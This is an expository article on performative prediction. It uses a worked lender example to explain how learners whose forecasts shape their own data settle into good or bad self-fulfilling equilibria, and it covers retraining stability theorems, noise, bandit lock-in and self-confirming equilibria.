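# How Noisy Learning Selects Among Self-Fulfilling Equilibria

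## Predictions and policies that produce their own evidence

A self-fulfilling prediction comes true because people act on it. If enough depositors believe that a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Forecasts of prices, elections and illness can also influence what they predict. A system that issues such forecasts and learns from the recorded outcomes is therefore learning partly from the effects of its own forecasts. It can have several resting states in which its forecasts match everything it records, and some can be far worse than others for the people affected. Economists, game theorists and machine-learning researchers have each partly explained which resting state a learner reaches and whether chance errors in its data later dislodge it.

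### A lender with three correct forecasts

Imagine a lender that forecasts a default probability p for a class of borrowers and sets their interest rate by it. A high forecast means a high rate, a high rate makes repayment harder, and so more borrowers default. The story comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, who founded the machine-learning study of predictions that influence their own targets. To give it numbers, let the true default frequency, once the lender has announced p and priced its loans by it, be

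f(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.4)(0.9 − p).

This f is the lender's response function. A forecast p is correct when f(p) = p, meaning p is a fixed point of f. This happens only where the product is zero, at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. A lender that announces 10% sees 10% of its borrowers default, and one that announces 90% sees 90% default, so neither would find a forecasting error in its records.

Now suppose the forecast is slightly off. The lender observes the default frequency exactly and announces that figure in the next round, so that each forecast is f of the one before. Close to a fixed point, every round multiplies the error by roughly the slope of f there. The slopes are easy to get, because at a fixed point only one term of the product's derivative survives:

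- f′(0.1) = 1 + (0.1 − 0.4)(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.76
- f′(0.4) = 1 + (0.4 − 0.1)(0.9 − 0.4) = 1.15
- f′(0.9) = 1 − (0.9 − 0.1)(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.60

Over ten rounds, a small error shrinks to about 6% of its size at 0.1 and to under 1% at 0.9, but grows to four times its size at 0.4. So 0.1 and 0.9 attract nearby forecasts and 0.4 repels them. A lender's forecast that starts at 0.39 moves to 0.3885 and keeps falling to 0.1, while one that starts at 0.41 climbs to 0.9. Because f rises from 0 to 1, no forecast ever jumps across 0.4, so every forecast that starts below 0.4 ends at 0.1 and every forecast that starts above it ends at 0.9. These two ranges are the basins of attraction of the two equilibria, and 0.4 is the border between them.

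The lender forecasts equally well at the 0.1 and 0.9 equilibria. A correct forecast p of a yes-or-no outcome has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at both. The equilibrium at 0.9 is worse because nine borrowers in ten default. A bad equilibrium is therefore a self-consistent state that is worse, by a stated measure, than another self-consistent state of the same system. For the lender, the measure is the share of borrowers who default.

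### From the bank run to the fixed-point proofs

The phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from sociology. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, tells a parable set in 1932 in which a rumour of insolvency brings down a solvent bank. He defines the prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true, and he warns that it sustains a "reign of error" because the prophet can cite the resulting events as proof. His main subject was racial discrimination. White unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Exclusion left those workers few jobs except with employers facing strikes, so the unionists had produced the strikebreaking they cited. As evidence that exclusion was the cause, Merton notes that strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared in industries where unions had admitted them. Someone had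 to change the policy deliberately, and Merton doubted that education or good will alone would break such a circle.

Merton's definition is narrower than that of a fixed point, because his prophecy must start out false, whereas a fixed point only has to be correct once people have acted on it. The lender's benign forecast of 0.1 therefore fulfils itself just as much as the ruinous one. Later writers rediscovered the idea and gave it new names. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" and Barry Barnes's "bootstrapped induction" among them.

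Economists had an older worry that public forecasts might be unable to come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern's 1928 thesis, which argued that any economic forecast published with authority would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. In a footnote, Merton called this opposite of the self-fulfilling prophecy the "suicidal prophecy". For example, when a traffic service announces that a road is empty, drivers switch to it and it fills up.

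Two 1954 papers showed that a forecast can come true even when people react to its publication. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts that draw voters towards the expected winner or the expected loser. Their argument can be drawn on a square graph, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on the vertical axis. The forecast and the outcome are equal along the diagonal. The response function runs from the left edge of the square to the right edge, so if it is continuous it must meet the diagonal at least once, and each meeting point is a forecast that comes true after publication. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several quantities at once.

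The argument allows the curve to cross the diagonal more than once. The lender's curve starts above the diagonal, at f(0) = 0.036. It drops below the diagonal at 0.1, rises above it at 0.4, and stays below it after 0.9. Each of these three crossings is a correct public prediction of the kind the proofs guarantee, and the proofs give no reason to expect one over another. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that there can also be several performatively stable models, the machine-learning counterpart of fixed points. Retraining such a model on the data it induces returns the same model.

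The existence result also has limits. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, observes that a forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the announcement, to calculate the correct prediction. A correct prediction might therefore exist without anyone finding it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that under uncertainty a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

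Finding a calibrated forecast has since become much easier. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can find one efficiently without knowing the response function or assuming that it is continuous. The forecaster runs an algorithm that keeps its predictions calibrated against any sequence of outcomes, then deploys a rule picked at random from those the algorithm used. The calibration error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations.

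This guarantee does not pick a fixed point either. All three of the lender's fixed points satisfy it, and so does a lender that tosses a coin each round to announce either 0.1 or 0.9. Calibration can also harm accuracy where there is no equilibrium at all, as an example from Perdomo shows. Let the outcome's probability be p + 0.01 for forecasts p up to one half and p − 0.01 for forecasts above it. No single forecast is correct, but a forecaster who alternates at random between one half and just above one half can get arbitrarily close to perfect calibration. The squared error is then about 0.25, the worst that any forecast can do here, whereas announcing 0 or 1 would give 0.01.

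### Changing the outcome and hiding it

A learner can produce its own evidence by changing what happens, as in the cases so far, or by deciding which outcomes it observes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review, uses the same bank to distinguish the two. In an outcome feedback loop, a higher interest rate causes defaults that enter the next round of training data. In a model feedback loop, the data come to include only the loans the bank approved.

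Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at any interest rate, so forecasts have no effect on repayment. A bank that believes the figure is 50%, and lends only when its estimate is below 20%, makes no loans, sees no repayments and goes on believing 50%. The opposite error would not last, because a bank that expected 5% of a group to default when half would do so would lend, lose money and correct its estimate. *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a lender that can "get stuck" in this way and whose losses from wrongly refused customers then grow without limit. In *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025), the bank learns a loan's profit only if it approves the loan and the applicant accepts, so an applicant who turns down an expensive offer leaves no repayment record either.

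One remedy is optimism, which means treating untested applicants as better risks than the data warrant, so that some of them get loans and the lender learns whether they repay. *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) notes a drawback, which is that the lender also makes more loans to people who default.

Chance works differently in the two channels. In the interest-rate story, a lender whose forecast is stuck at 0.9 still lends, so now and then unusually many of its borrowers repay and the forecast moves. A bank that refuses everyone has no borrowers, so even larger random fluctuations in repayment would not change its forecast.

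Real cases often mix the channels. Fybish and Susnjak's clinical example is a model that predicts death. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. The prediction has helped cause the death. It has also kept anyone from observing the patient under treatment, where a recovery would have counted against it. The interest-rate example also becomes mixed when someone tries to fix it. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the lender could forecast default separately for each interest rate. If it had accurate forecasts for every rate, it would see that low-interest loans get repaid. But it has to make some low-interest loans to learn this, and at 0.9 it makes none.

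### Where the noise comes from

A real lender sees a batch of loans, never the exact frequency f(p). A simple learning rule for that situation is

new forecast = old forecast + a × (observed frequency − old forecast),

where a is the step size, the distance that one new observation or batch moves the learner. With a = 1 the lender copies the latest figure. With a = 1/t in round t it keeps a running average, and each new batch counts for less than the last. With a constant a below one it forgets old data at a steady rate. In every case the average movement is a × (f(p) − p), so the fixed points stay where they were. The rest of the movement is noise.

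The size of the noise depends on the batch. At the 0.1 equilibrium, the default frequency has a standard deviation of 0.03 among 100 loans and about 0.095 among 10. Step size matters as much. If the lender updates after each loan with a = 0.05, eight defaults in a row move its estimate from 0.1 across the border at 0.4, while crossing back from 0.9 takes sixteen repayments in a row. These counts are crude, because an unbroken streak is only one of many possible routes, but they suggest that noise could upset the good equilibrium more easily than the bad one. The time either escape takes depends very steeply on the step size.

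Finite samples are the most common source of noise. Exploration also adds noise, as when a lender deliberately offers some loans that it would reject based on its forecast. So do mistakes, such as a clerk approving the wrong file or a player in a game picking the wrong action. The pool of applicants also changes from month to month, which slightly shifts the response function itself. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) studies groups of users who move between competing learners while the learners retrain. It identifies which equilibria are stable under small disturbances and leaves noisy updates, including those from finite samples, to future work.

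Without noise, a lender could stay at the repelling equilibrium at 0.4 forever, but even a little noise drives it away. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) proves a related result for a learner who applies Bayes' rule within a wrong model of the world. The long-run frequencies of such a learner's actions converge to a repelling equilibrium with probability zero.

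Attracting equilibria are harder to rule out, and there can be many of them. In *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019), people decide whether to acquire a qualification in response to the rule that will assess them. Depending on how the cost of qualifying varies across people, a single group can have any number of locally stable qualification rates, and its initial level of investment can determine which one it reaches.

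Exploration may change the basins of attraction themselves, as well as perturb a learner within them. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) analyses self-consistency training, which rewards a model for agreeing with its own answers. Suppose there are ten possible answers, one of which has a 30% share while the others split the rest evenly. By the paper's formula, the critical strength of exploration is then (10/9) × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.23 on the paper's scale. In the noiseless dynamics, stronger exploration returns the model to an even spread over all ten answers, while weaker exploration lets the leading answer end with a majority, whether or not it is right.

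Shocks to the economy can play the same role as sampling error. *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth* (2023) contains a model similar to the lender example. More borrowing raises economic activity, which makes default less likely, and several expected default probabilities can be self-fulfilling. The model economy spends long stretches with little borrowing, high interest rates and frequent default, until a run of good shocks moves it to the better regime.

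All of this noise acts over time and leaves the several equilibria in place. Noise in what people know when they decide can instead reduce them to one. Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, apply it to bank runs and find that self-fulfilling beliefs lead to only one outcome when depositors act on noisy signals. The lender, however, still faces several equilibria.

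### What "robustly avoided" means

A noisy learner that can escape a bad equilibrium may still return to it, so the ability to escape does not show that the learner robustly avoids that equilibrium. Robust avoidance requires that the learner spend only a small share of its time there in the long run. This must hold under many kinds of noise, because a result that depends on one convenient kind reflects that noise rather than a general property of the learner. The share must also become small within a time span that matters to the people affected.

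A lender can fail on any of these counts while passing the others. It might leave 0.9 regularly but return just as regularly. It might escape when it experiments with cheap loans but not when its only noise is sampling error. Or its long-run average might be excellent but take more loans to emerge than any bank will ever issue. The criterion needs one adjustment for learners with shrinking steps, because a single run may settle permanently and so spend either all or none of the long run in the bad state. For these learners, the share of runs that end in the bad state has to be small.

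## Repeated retraining without noise

Before asking whether noise can move a learner out of a bad equilibrium, it helps to know how many resting states the learner has without noise and which starting points lead to each. For now, we assume that every batch of data is large enough for the lender to measure f(p) exactly. The theory of performative prediction began with this case, and its best-known theorem gives conditions under which the selection problem cannot arise.

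### Stable models and optimal models

The lender announces a single number p, but a real credit model has many parameters, collected in a vector θ. Deploying the model can change who applies, what they report about themselves, and who repays. The distribution map D maps each θ to D(θ), the distribution of the data that appear once θ is in use. For the lender, an outcome drawn from D(p) is a default with probability f(p).

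Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a data point z, for instance its squared error. Write R(φ, θ) for the expected loss of a model φ on the data that θ produces:

R(φ, θ) = E[ℓ(z; φ)], where z comes from D(θ).

The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on its own data, PR(θ) = R(θ, θ). Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues define two standards that a model can meet:

- θ is performatively stable if R(θ, θ) ≤ R(φ, θ) for every model φ.
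- θ is performatively optimal if R(θ, θ) ≤ R(φ, φ) for every model φ.

A stable model does at least as well as any rival on the data the stable model produces, while an optimal model does at least as well as any rival when each is evaluated on the data it would itself produce.

The lender shows how far apart the two can be. Under squared error, the best forecast for the data D(p) is f(p), so the stable forecasts are the fixed points 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The performative risk is

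PR(p) = f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²,

which is at least 0.09 at all three fixed points but only 0.036 at p = 0. A lender that announces that nobody will default is slightly wrong, since 3.6% of its borrowers do, but its low interest rate makes repayment so predictable that its squared error is lower than at any of the three correct forecasts. Retraining would not keep it there. The lender would see the 3.6%, raise its forecast, and climb to 0.1. Only a forecaster that optimised its own influence would stay at 0.

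### Why weak influence leaves one resting state

Let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces after θ has been in use, meaning the φ that minimises R(φ, θ). Repeated retraining deploys θ, then G(θ), then G(G(θ)), and so on. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that this sequence converges to a single stable model if deployment influences the data weakly enough. Three numbers enter the condition:

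- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move. If two models differ by a distance d, their data distributions differ by at most εd in earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how strongly the data affect the gradient of the loss. Moving a data point by a distance d changes the gradient by at most βd.
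- The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss singles out its minimum. The gradient grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum.

Let θ and θ′ be two deployed models, with retrained successors u = G(θ) and v = G(θ′). The proof uses the gradient of the expected loss at v.

1. On the data D(θ′), the gradient at v is zero, because v minimises the loss there.
2. Replacing D(θ′) with D(θ) moves the data by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ on average, so the gradient at v changes by at most βε‖θ − θ′‖. On D(θ), it is therefore no larger than that.
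3. On D(θ), the minimum lies at u, so the gradient at v is at least γ‖u − v‖.

Steps 2 and 3 together give γ‖u − v‖ ≤ βε‖θ − θ′‖, or

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖, with ρ = εβ/γ.

(If the minimum lies on the edge of the permitted range, the gradient there need not be zero, but a slightly longer argument leads to the same inequality.)

Suppose ρ is below one. If s and s′ were both stable, retraining would leave both unchanged, and the inequality would become ‖s − s′‖ ≤ ρ‖s − s′‖, which is possible only if s = s′. A stable model must also exist, because each retraining step is at most ρ times as long as the one before, so the steps add up to a finite distance and the sequence converges to a limit. With ρ = 0.8, ten rounds remove at least 89% of the initial distance to that limit, wherever the learner starts.

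So there is no selection problem below the threshold. With one parameter and squared error, β equals γ, and ρ is the steepest slope of the response function f. The average slope of f between any two fixed points is exactly one, so f cannot have two fixed points if its slope is below one everywhere. The lender's response function is steepest near p = 0.47, where its slope is 1.16. The lender's influence on its borrowers is only slightly too strong for the theorem to apply, but that is enough to produce three equilibria.

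Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that convergence can also fail if any one of the theorem's assumptions does not hold. For example, the loss could be yθ for θ between −1 and 1, with the outcome y equal to εθ. This loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature. The only stable model is 0, but a learner that starts at any other point jumps to one end of the range and then alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. The theorem also assumes that the learner trains on all the data its deployment produces. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that a learner can lose the guarantee if it retrains only on the outcomes it observes. This matters for any bank that never sees how rejected applicants would have repaid.

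### A unique stable model can be the worst one

Even if there is only one stable model, it may not be a good one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues showed that if the loss changes by at most L per unit of movement in the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. In a credit-scoring simulation with two features that applicants could manipulate, retraining settled close to the optimum when applicants adapted weakly and oscillated when they adapted strongly.

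But the bound can be too loose to be of any use. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, give an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk of all. With convenient numbers, it runs as follows. A model is a single number θ between −10 and 10, its deployment produces the outcome z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. On fixed data z, the best choice is θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and the learner converges to 0. Here ρ is 0.75, comfortably below the threshold. Yet the performative risk is

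PR(θ) = θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ²,

which is highest at 0 and falls to −25 at either end of the range. The learner moves steadily towards the worst model available. The distance bound permits this, because it comes to 15 here and no model is more than 10 away from 0.

Miller and colleagues prove that when ρ is below 1/2, and under a further condition on how the data distributions mix, the performative risk is convex, so a search for the optimum can't get stuck in a separate local minimum. In this family of examples, retraining still converges when ρ is between 1/2 and 1, but possibly to the maximum of the performative risk.

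Miller and colleagues' example has only one self-consistent state, so noise could not move the learner to a better one, and this failure is not a bad equilibrium in the lender's sense. Performative risk measures only the forecaster's loss, so it would not single out the lender's bad equilibrium either.

### Beyond the threshold

When ρ is one or more, the theorem gives no guarantee, but retraining may still converge. For example, a response curve can be steep in one place and still cross the diagonal only once. However, three kinds of failure become possible.

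A stable model may not exist. In an example from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. A forecast of 1 produces an outcome of 0, and a forecast of 0 produces an outcome of 1, so the retrained forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. This example depends on the sudden jump in the response. If the response is continuous, the loss is convex and the range of models is bounded, at least one stable model exists. Jumps do occur in practice, as Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. Public schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and in data from Wisconsin, actual graduation rates jump at that cutoff.

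Another is that there may be several stable models, as there are for the lender.

The third is that the learner may never settle even though a stable model exists. If drivers overreact to a traffic forecast, for example, the response might have a slope of −1.5 at its fixed point. Each round of retraining would then reverse the error and make it 50% larger. With several learners, the behavior can be far more irregular. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, study several decision-makers who predict the same outcome. In their model, cautious learners reach a stable and optimal state, but learners that update too aggressively can become chaotic. They prove a formal version of chaos in which two trajectories can repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate.

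Smaller steps can reduce overshooting, but they don't eliminate any of the self-fulfilling equilibria. With a step size of a, each round multiplies a small error by 1 − a + a·f′, where f′ is the slope of the response at the fixed point. For the traffic forecast, a = 0.5 changes the factor from −1.5 to −0.25, and the forecast settles. At the lender's repelling equilibrium of 0.4, where the slope is 1.15, the factor exceeds one for every positive a. A lender that takes smaller steps moves away from 0.4 more slowly, but the basins stay the same.

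### Several lenders at once

Competing lenders also influence each other's data. Suppose two lenders share a market. When either raises its forecast by one point, the default rate rises by 0.6 points among its own borrowers and by 0.5 points among its rival's, because many people borrow from both. Either lender's forecast would converge on its own, because 0.6 is below one. But if both lenders raise their forecasts by one point, each sees defaults rise by 1.1 points, and the next round of retraining amplifies the change.

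*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) turns this into a general condition. It puts the influences into a matrix whose entry in row i and column j limits how far learner j's deployment can move learner i's best response. The spectral radius of the matrix is the factor by which each application eventually stretches a change when the matrix is applied repeatedly. For the two lenders, it is 1.1. If the spectral radius is below one, simultaneous retraining converges geometrically to a unique stable state from any starting point. With a single learner, this is the condition of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues.

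Keeping the whole matrix makes the condition much less strict than earlier ones, which combined all the influences into one number. If 100 learners form a ring and each passes 0.9 of any change on to the next, the spectral radius is 0.9, so they converge. One earlier test uses the square root of the sum of squared influences, which is 9 in this example and too large to certify convergence.

When the spectral radius is above one, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct systems that no learner relying on its own observations can handle well. These learners do badly because they must work out which of two possible worlds they are in, and the noise hides the answer for a long time. With a spectral radius of 1.01, the expected excess loss grows in proportion to time for the first 50 rounds, whatever learning rule they use. But this result covers only specially built systems over a limited period, and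 other systems above the threshold may be easy to learn. We also learn little about selection from it, because each of the two worlds has just one equilibrium.

### How hard it is to find a stable model

When ρ is even slightly above one, a better search method than retraining is unlikely to always find a stable model efficiently. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding even an approximately stable model is then PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient general method for finding it. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game is just as hard. The result holds even for a quadratic loss and a distribution map that shifts the data linearly.

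Only a narrow range of ρ separates easy problems from hard ones. If the required precision is δ, problems become hard at a ρ of about 1 + δ/0.0147, while efficient algorithms exist when ρ exceeds 1 by a smaller multiple of δ. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove, without relying on any unproved assumption about PPAD, that any method that searches by evaluating the retraining map needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case.

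The difficulty comes from having many parameters. With a single forecast, a lender can find a fixed point by bisection. If it forecasts a default rate of 0, more people default than forecast, and if it forecasts 1, fewer do, so a fixed point lies in between. When it tries 0.5, 51.6% default, which is again more than forecast, so a fixed point lies between 0.5 and 1. Ten such halvings narrow the range to a thousandth and lead the lender to the fixed point at 0.9. This is the bad equilibrium, and the search ends there only because its first trial happened to fall above 0.4.

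The hardness result suggests that when a model has thousands of parameters, stable models may be so hard to reach that retraining never arrives at one in practice. The question of which equilibrium retraining selects would then be about a limit that nobody observes. But the result describes worst cases, and stable models may be much easier to reach with real response functions.

### Mapping the basins

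The lender's two basins were easy to find because a single number separates them. With many parameters, the borders are curved surfaces, and it is hard to tell from a learner's starting point where it will end up. *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Dong, Zhang and Ratliff, 2021) shows how to certify part of a basin without computing its border.

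Suppose a learner takes many small steps down the gradient of its current loss, ignoring its own effect on the data. A learner that accounted for that effect would always move downhill on the performative risk. The ordinary learner's steps differ from these by an extra term, which comes from the influence it ignores. If the performative risk is steep enough compared with this term, the ordinary learner still moves towards the minimum.

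To make this precise, they take a local minimum x* of the performative risk and a radius r within which the risk lies between two parabolas:

c₁|x − x*|² ≤ PR(x) − PR(x*) ≤ c₂|x − x*|².

If the ignored push is also small enough within that radius, retraining from any point closer to x* than r√(c₁/c₂) leads to x* or to a small neighbourhood of it. A second condition, called performative alignment, does not need the parabolas. It requires that the push never point uphill, and it guarantees that x* attracts all sufficiently close starting points.

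They test the first condition on an example similar to the lender, in which a forecast x produces a yes-or-no outcome, and 0 and 1 are both stable. The parabolas fit around 0 up to r = 0.4, with c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 1.78, so the theorem guarantees that every start up to 0.21 converges to 0. In their simulations the true basin ends at 0.23, so the guaranteed range, which can't extend past the basin, covers most of it.

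The example also shows how unequal basins can be. Both stable forecasts are perfectly accurate, but 0 attracts only the lowest 23% of starting forecasts and 1 attracts nearly all the rest. A learner that starts at a random forecast is therefore more than three times as likely to end at 1 as at 0, whether or not that is the better outcome. By the same calculation, the lender has a 40% chance of reaching the good equilibrium. Without noise, the starting point determines which equilibrium the learner reaches, so a developer who knew the basins could avoid a bad equilibrium by choosing where to start. However, the certificate requires knowing the performative risk throughout a region, and a lender that has deployed only one model has observed that risk at only one point.

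### Mixtures of models are always stable

The obstacles so far arise when the learner must choose a single model. Farina and Perdomo show that nearly all of these obstacles disappear if the learner may pick at random among several models.

The result uses regret, which is the total loss of the models that a learner deployed minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same data. A learner is no-regret if its regret per round shrinks to zero, whatever data it receives. Many common methods are no-regret, including gradient descent with suitably shrinking steps and, for losses with enough curvature, retraining on all past data instead of only the latest batch.

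Suppose a no-regret learner deploys the models θ₁, …, θ_T, one per round, and then draws one of them at random for each future use. This mixture is stable in the sense that, on the data it produces, no single model would have an expected loss lower than the mixture's by more than the regret divided by T. Low regret means that no single model would have done much better on the recorded data, and those data differ from what each deployed model would produce on average only by chance errors with an expected value of zero. This argument requires no assumptions about the distribution map, so the response may be discontinuous and ρ may be arbitrarily large.

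For a lender that sees one loan per round and forecasts the average of all its past outcomes, the bound after T rounds is (1 + ln T)/T. After 1,000 rounds, no fixed forecast could beat the mixture by more than about 0.008 in expected squared error. The method also converges in the alternating example. Starting from 0, the averages run 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and approach 1/2, which is the performative optimum but not a fixed point. The same theorem holds for any number of interacting learners if each has low regret on its own data.

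Farina and Perdomo think this explains why common training methods do not produce runaway feedback loops. But the result does little to identify which equilibrium a learner reaches. A lender that stays at 0.1 forever has no regret, and neither does one that stays at 0.9, so both count as stable.

A stable mixture need not consist of stable models. For example, a lender could toss a coin to announce either 0 or 1. When it announces 0, 3.6% of borrowers default, and when it announces 1, 94.6% do. Its average squared error is 0.045. On the same data, even the best single forecast would have an error of about 0.25, because half the time almost everyone repays and half the time almost nobody does. The mixture is therefore stable by a wide margin, although neither forecast is a fixed point and 49% of borrowers default. A learner whose forecasts swing between extremes could meet this stability condition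 indefinitely, because the theorem describes the average over the learner's history and does not limit how far the current model is from any resting state.

Farina and Perdomo leave open which distribution maps make stable solutions optimal as well.

### When a stable signal wins

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion by assuming more about the response. Suppose a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and promotes the videos with high predictions. Part of the watch time reflects the quality of the video, and the rest reflects the promotion. Hardt writes the expected outcome as

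αq + βh,

where q is the quality of the video, h is the deployed prediction, and α and β are the strengths of the two influences. (This β is not the smoothness constant from before.) The platform retrains with squared error plus a penalty δh² that discourages large predictions. Each round then replaces h with

(αq + βh)/(1 + δ).

This is a straight line in h with a single fixed point at αq/(1 + δ − β). Retraining converges to that point whenever |β| < 1 + δ. A large enough penalty therefore makes the final predictions proportional to quality, however strong the feedback.

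In an example with α = 0.1 and β = 2, the platform's influence is twenty times as strong as quality's. Without a penalty, errors double every round. With a penalty of δ = 4, they shrink to 40% of their size each round. Video A has a quality of 2 and video B a quality of 1, but the platform starts with the ranking badly wrong, predicting 0 for A and 10 for B. After one round, the predictions are 0.04 and 4.02. After seven rounds, A has moved ahead of B, and the predictions eventually settle at about 0.067 and 0.033, which are far too small but in the right order. Hardt proves that rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after every round has a similar effect for any positive β, unless the starting predictions are exactly opposite to the true ranking.

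The penalty here affects the final ranking as well as the speed of convergence. Without it, the performatively stable prediction is αq/(1 − β), or −0.1q, which reverses the correct ranking of the videos. If the platform could be placed at that point, its data would confirm the inverted ranking. The penalised learner learns the correct ranking because it does not converge to a stable model of the original loss.

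The theorem requires the response to be a straight line, but the lender's response is S-shaped, with a slope of 0.51 at 0, 1.16 in the middle and 0.31 at 1. A straight line crosses the diagonal at most once unless it coincides with it, so the assumption itself rules out competing equilibria. Hardt extends the result to some curved responses, such as the S-shaped logistic curve, if the learner's loss has a matching curve built in. This amounts to measuring forecasts on a new scale that makes the response straight. No change of scale can straighten the lender's response, because its three fixed points would remain fixed points on the new scale, and a straight line cannot have exactly three.

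Anagnostides and colleagues warn that stronger regularisation can eliminate meaningful equilibria. In the lender's case, which equilibrium a penalty eliminates depends on whether the bank codes a default as 1 or as 0. If the bank codes it as 1 and retrains its default forecast with a penalty of δ = 0.1, each new forecast is f(p)/1.1. The bad equilibrium near 0.9 vanishes, as does the border at 0.4, and the forecast settles at about 0.07 from every start. If the bank codes a default as 0, its software predicts repayment instead, and the same penalty pulls the predicted repayment rate towards zero. The good equilibrium then vanishes, and every start leads to a forecast of about 92% default.

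## Policies that hide the evidence against them

The lenders in the previous section kept lending whatever they forecast, so their records always showed how their forecasts had turned out. The bank that refused a whole group of applicants had no such records to correct its opinion of them, which was wrong from the start. A little bad luck early on can also lead a bank that starts out neutral to refuse a group and never learn that it was wrong.

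### How a few bad loans end the search

Suppose a bank makes one loan a day and can choose between two groups of applicants. It knows from long experience that half of its loans to the first group make a profit. The second group is new, and the bank doesn't know that 60% of loans to it would make a profit. Profits and losses are equally large in both groups. Statisticians call this problem a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine, and call each option an arm.

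The bank is greedy, meaning it always lends to the group with the higher estimated success rate. After s profitable loans and d defaults in the new group, its estimate for that group is (s + 1)/(s + d + 2), the Bayesian estimate for someone who initially considers every success rate equally likely. The estimate starts at 1/2, and we assume the bank breaks ties in favour of the new group. If the first loan defaults, which has a 40% chance, the estimate drops to 1/3 and the bank goes back to the old group. It never lends to the new group again, so the estimate stays at 1/3.

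A good first loan does not make the bank safe. Its estimate is at least 1/2 for as long as successes at least equal defaults, so it quits as soon as defaults are one ahead. Let r be the chance that this ever happens. Either the first loan fails, or it succeeds and the bank must first lose its lead of one and then fall one behind, each with chance r. So

r = 0.4 + 0.6r².

The solutions are 2/3 and 1. The smaller one is correct because successes outnumber defaults on average, so the bank may never fall behind. The greedy bank therefore abandons the better group with probability 2/3, even though its data are accurate and its model of the new group includes the truth.

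A more tolerant bank is less likely to make a permanent mistake. If it stops lending only when defaults outnumber repayments by k, the chance of that mistake is (2/3)ᵏ. This is 13% for k = 5 and under 2% for k = 10, but it is above zero for every finite k.

A learner that plans ahead can make the same mistake as a greedy one. In *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974), Michael Rothschild studied a shop that chooses between two prices and correctly weighs today's profit against the value of learning. With positive probability, the shop ends up charging the worse price forever. It values future profits less than present ones, so after enough bad luck with the better price, another trial costs more than the shop expects to gain from it. In *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (2021), Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack note that if a learner's models include the truth, its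 chance of settling on the wrong option shrinks to zero as it becomes perfectly patient.

Later work on pricing found that a seller can also get stuck while customers keep arriving and buying. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2012) studied a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is true. For example, the share of visitors who buy at price a might be either 1 − 0.12a or 0.65 − 0.05a. The best price is about 4.17 on the first curve and 6.50 on the second. A seller who gives the first curve a probability of 3/7 does best on average by charging 5. But at that price 40% of visitors buy on either curve, so the sales figures can't shift the seller's belief, however many visitors come. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi showed that a seller who always charges the price that currently looks best can drift into such a belief and stay there. Small deliberate price changes prevent this, since the two curves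 differ at every other price.

### From policy to data and back

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine called this kind of resting state a self-confirming equilibrium in 1993. In such an equilibrium, an agent's behaviour is optimal given its beliefs, and nothing it observes while behaving that way contradicts those beliefs. The bank that has stopped lending to the new group is an example. It is right about the loans it makes, and it doesn't discover that it is wrong about the others because it never sees how they would have turned out.

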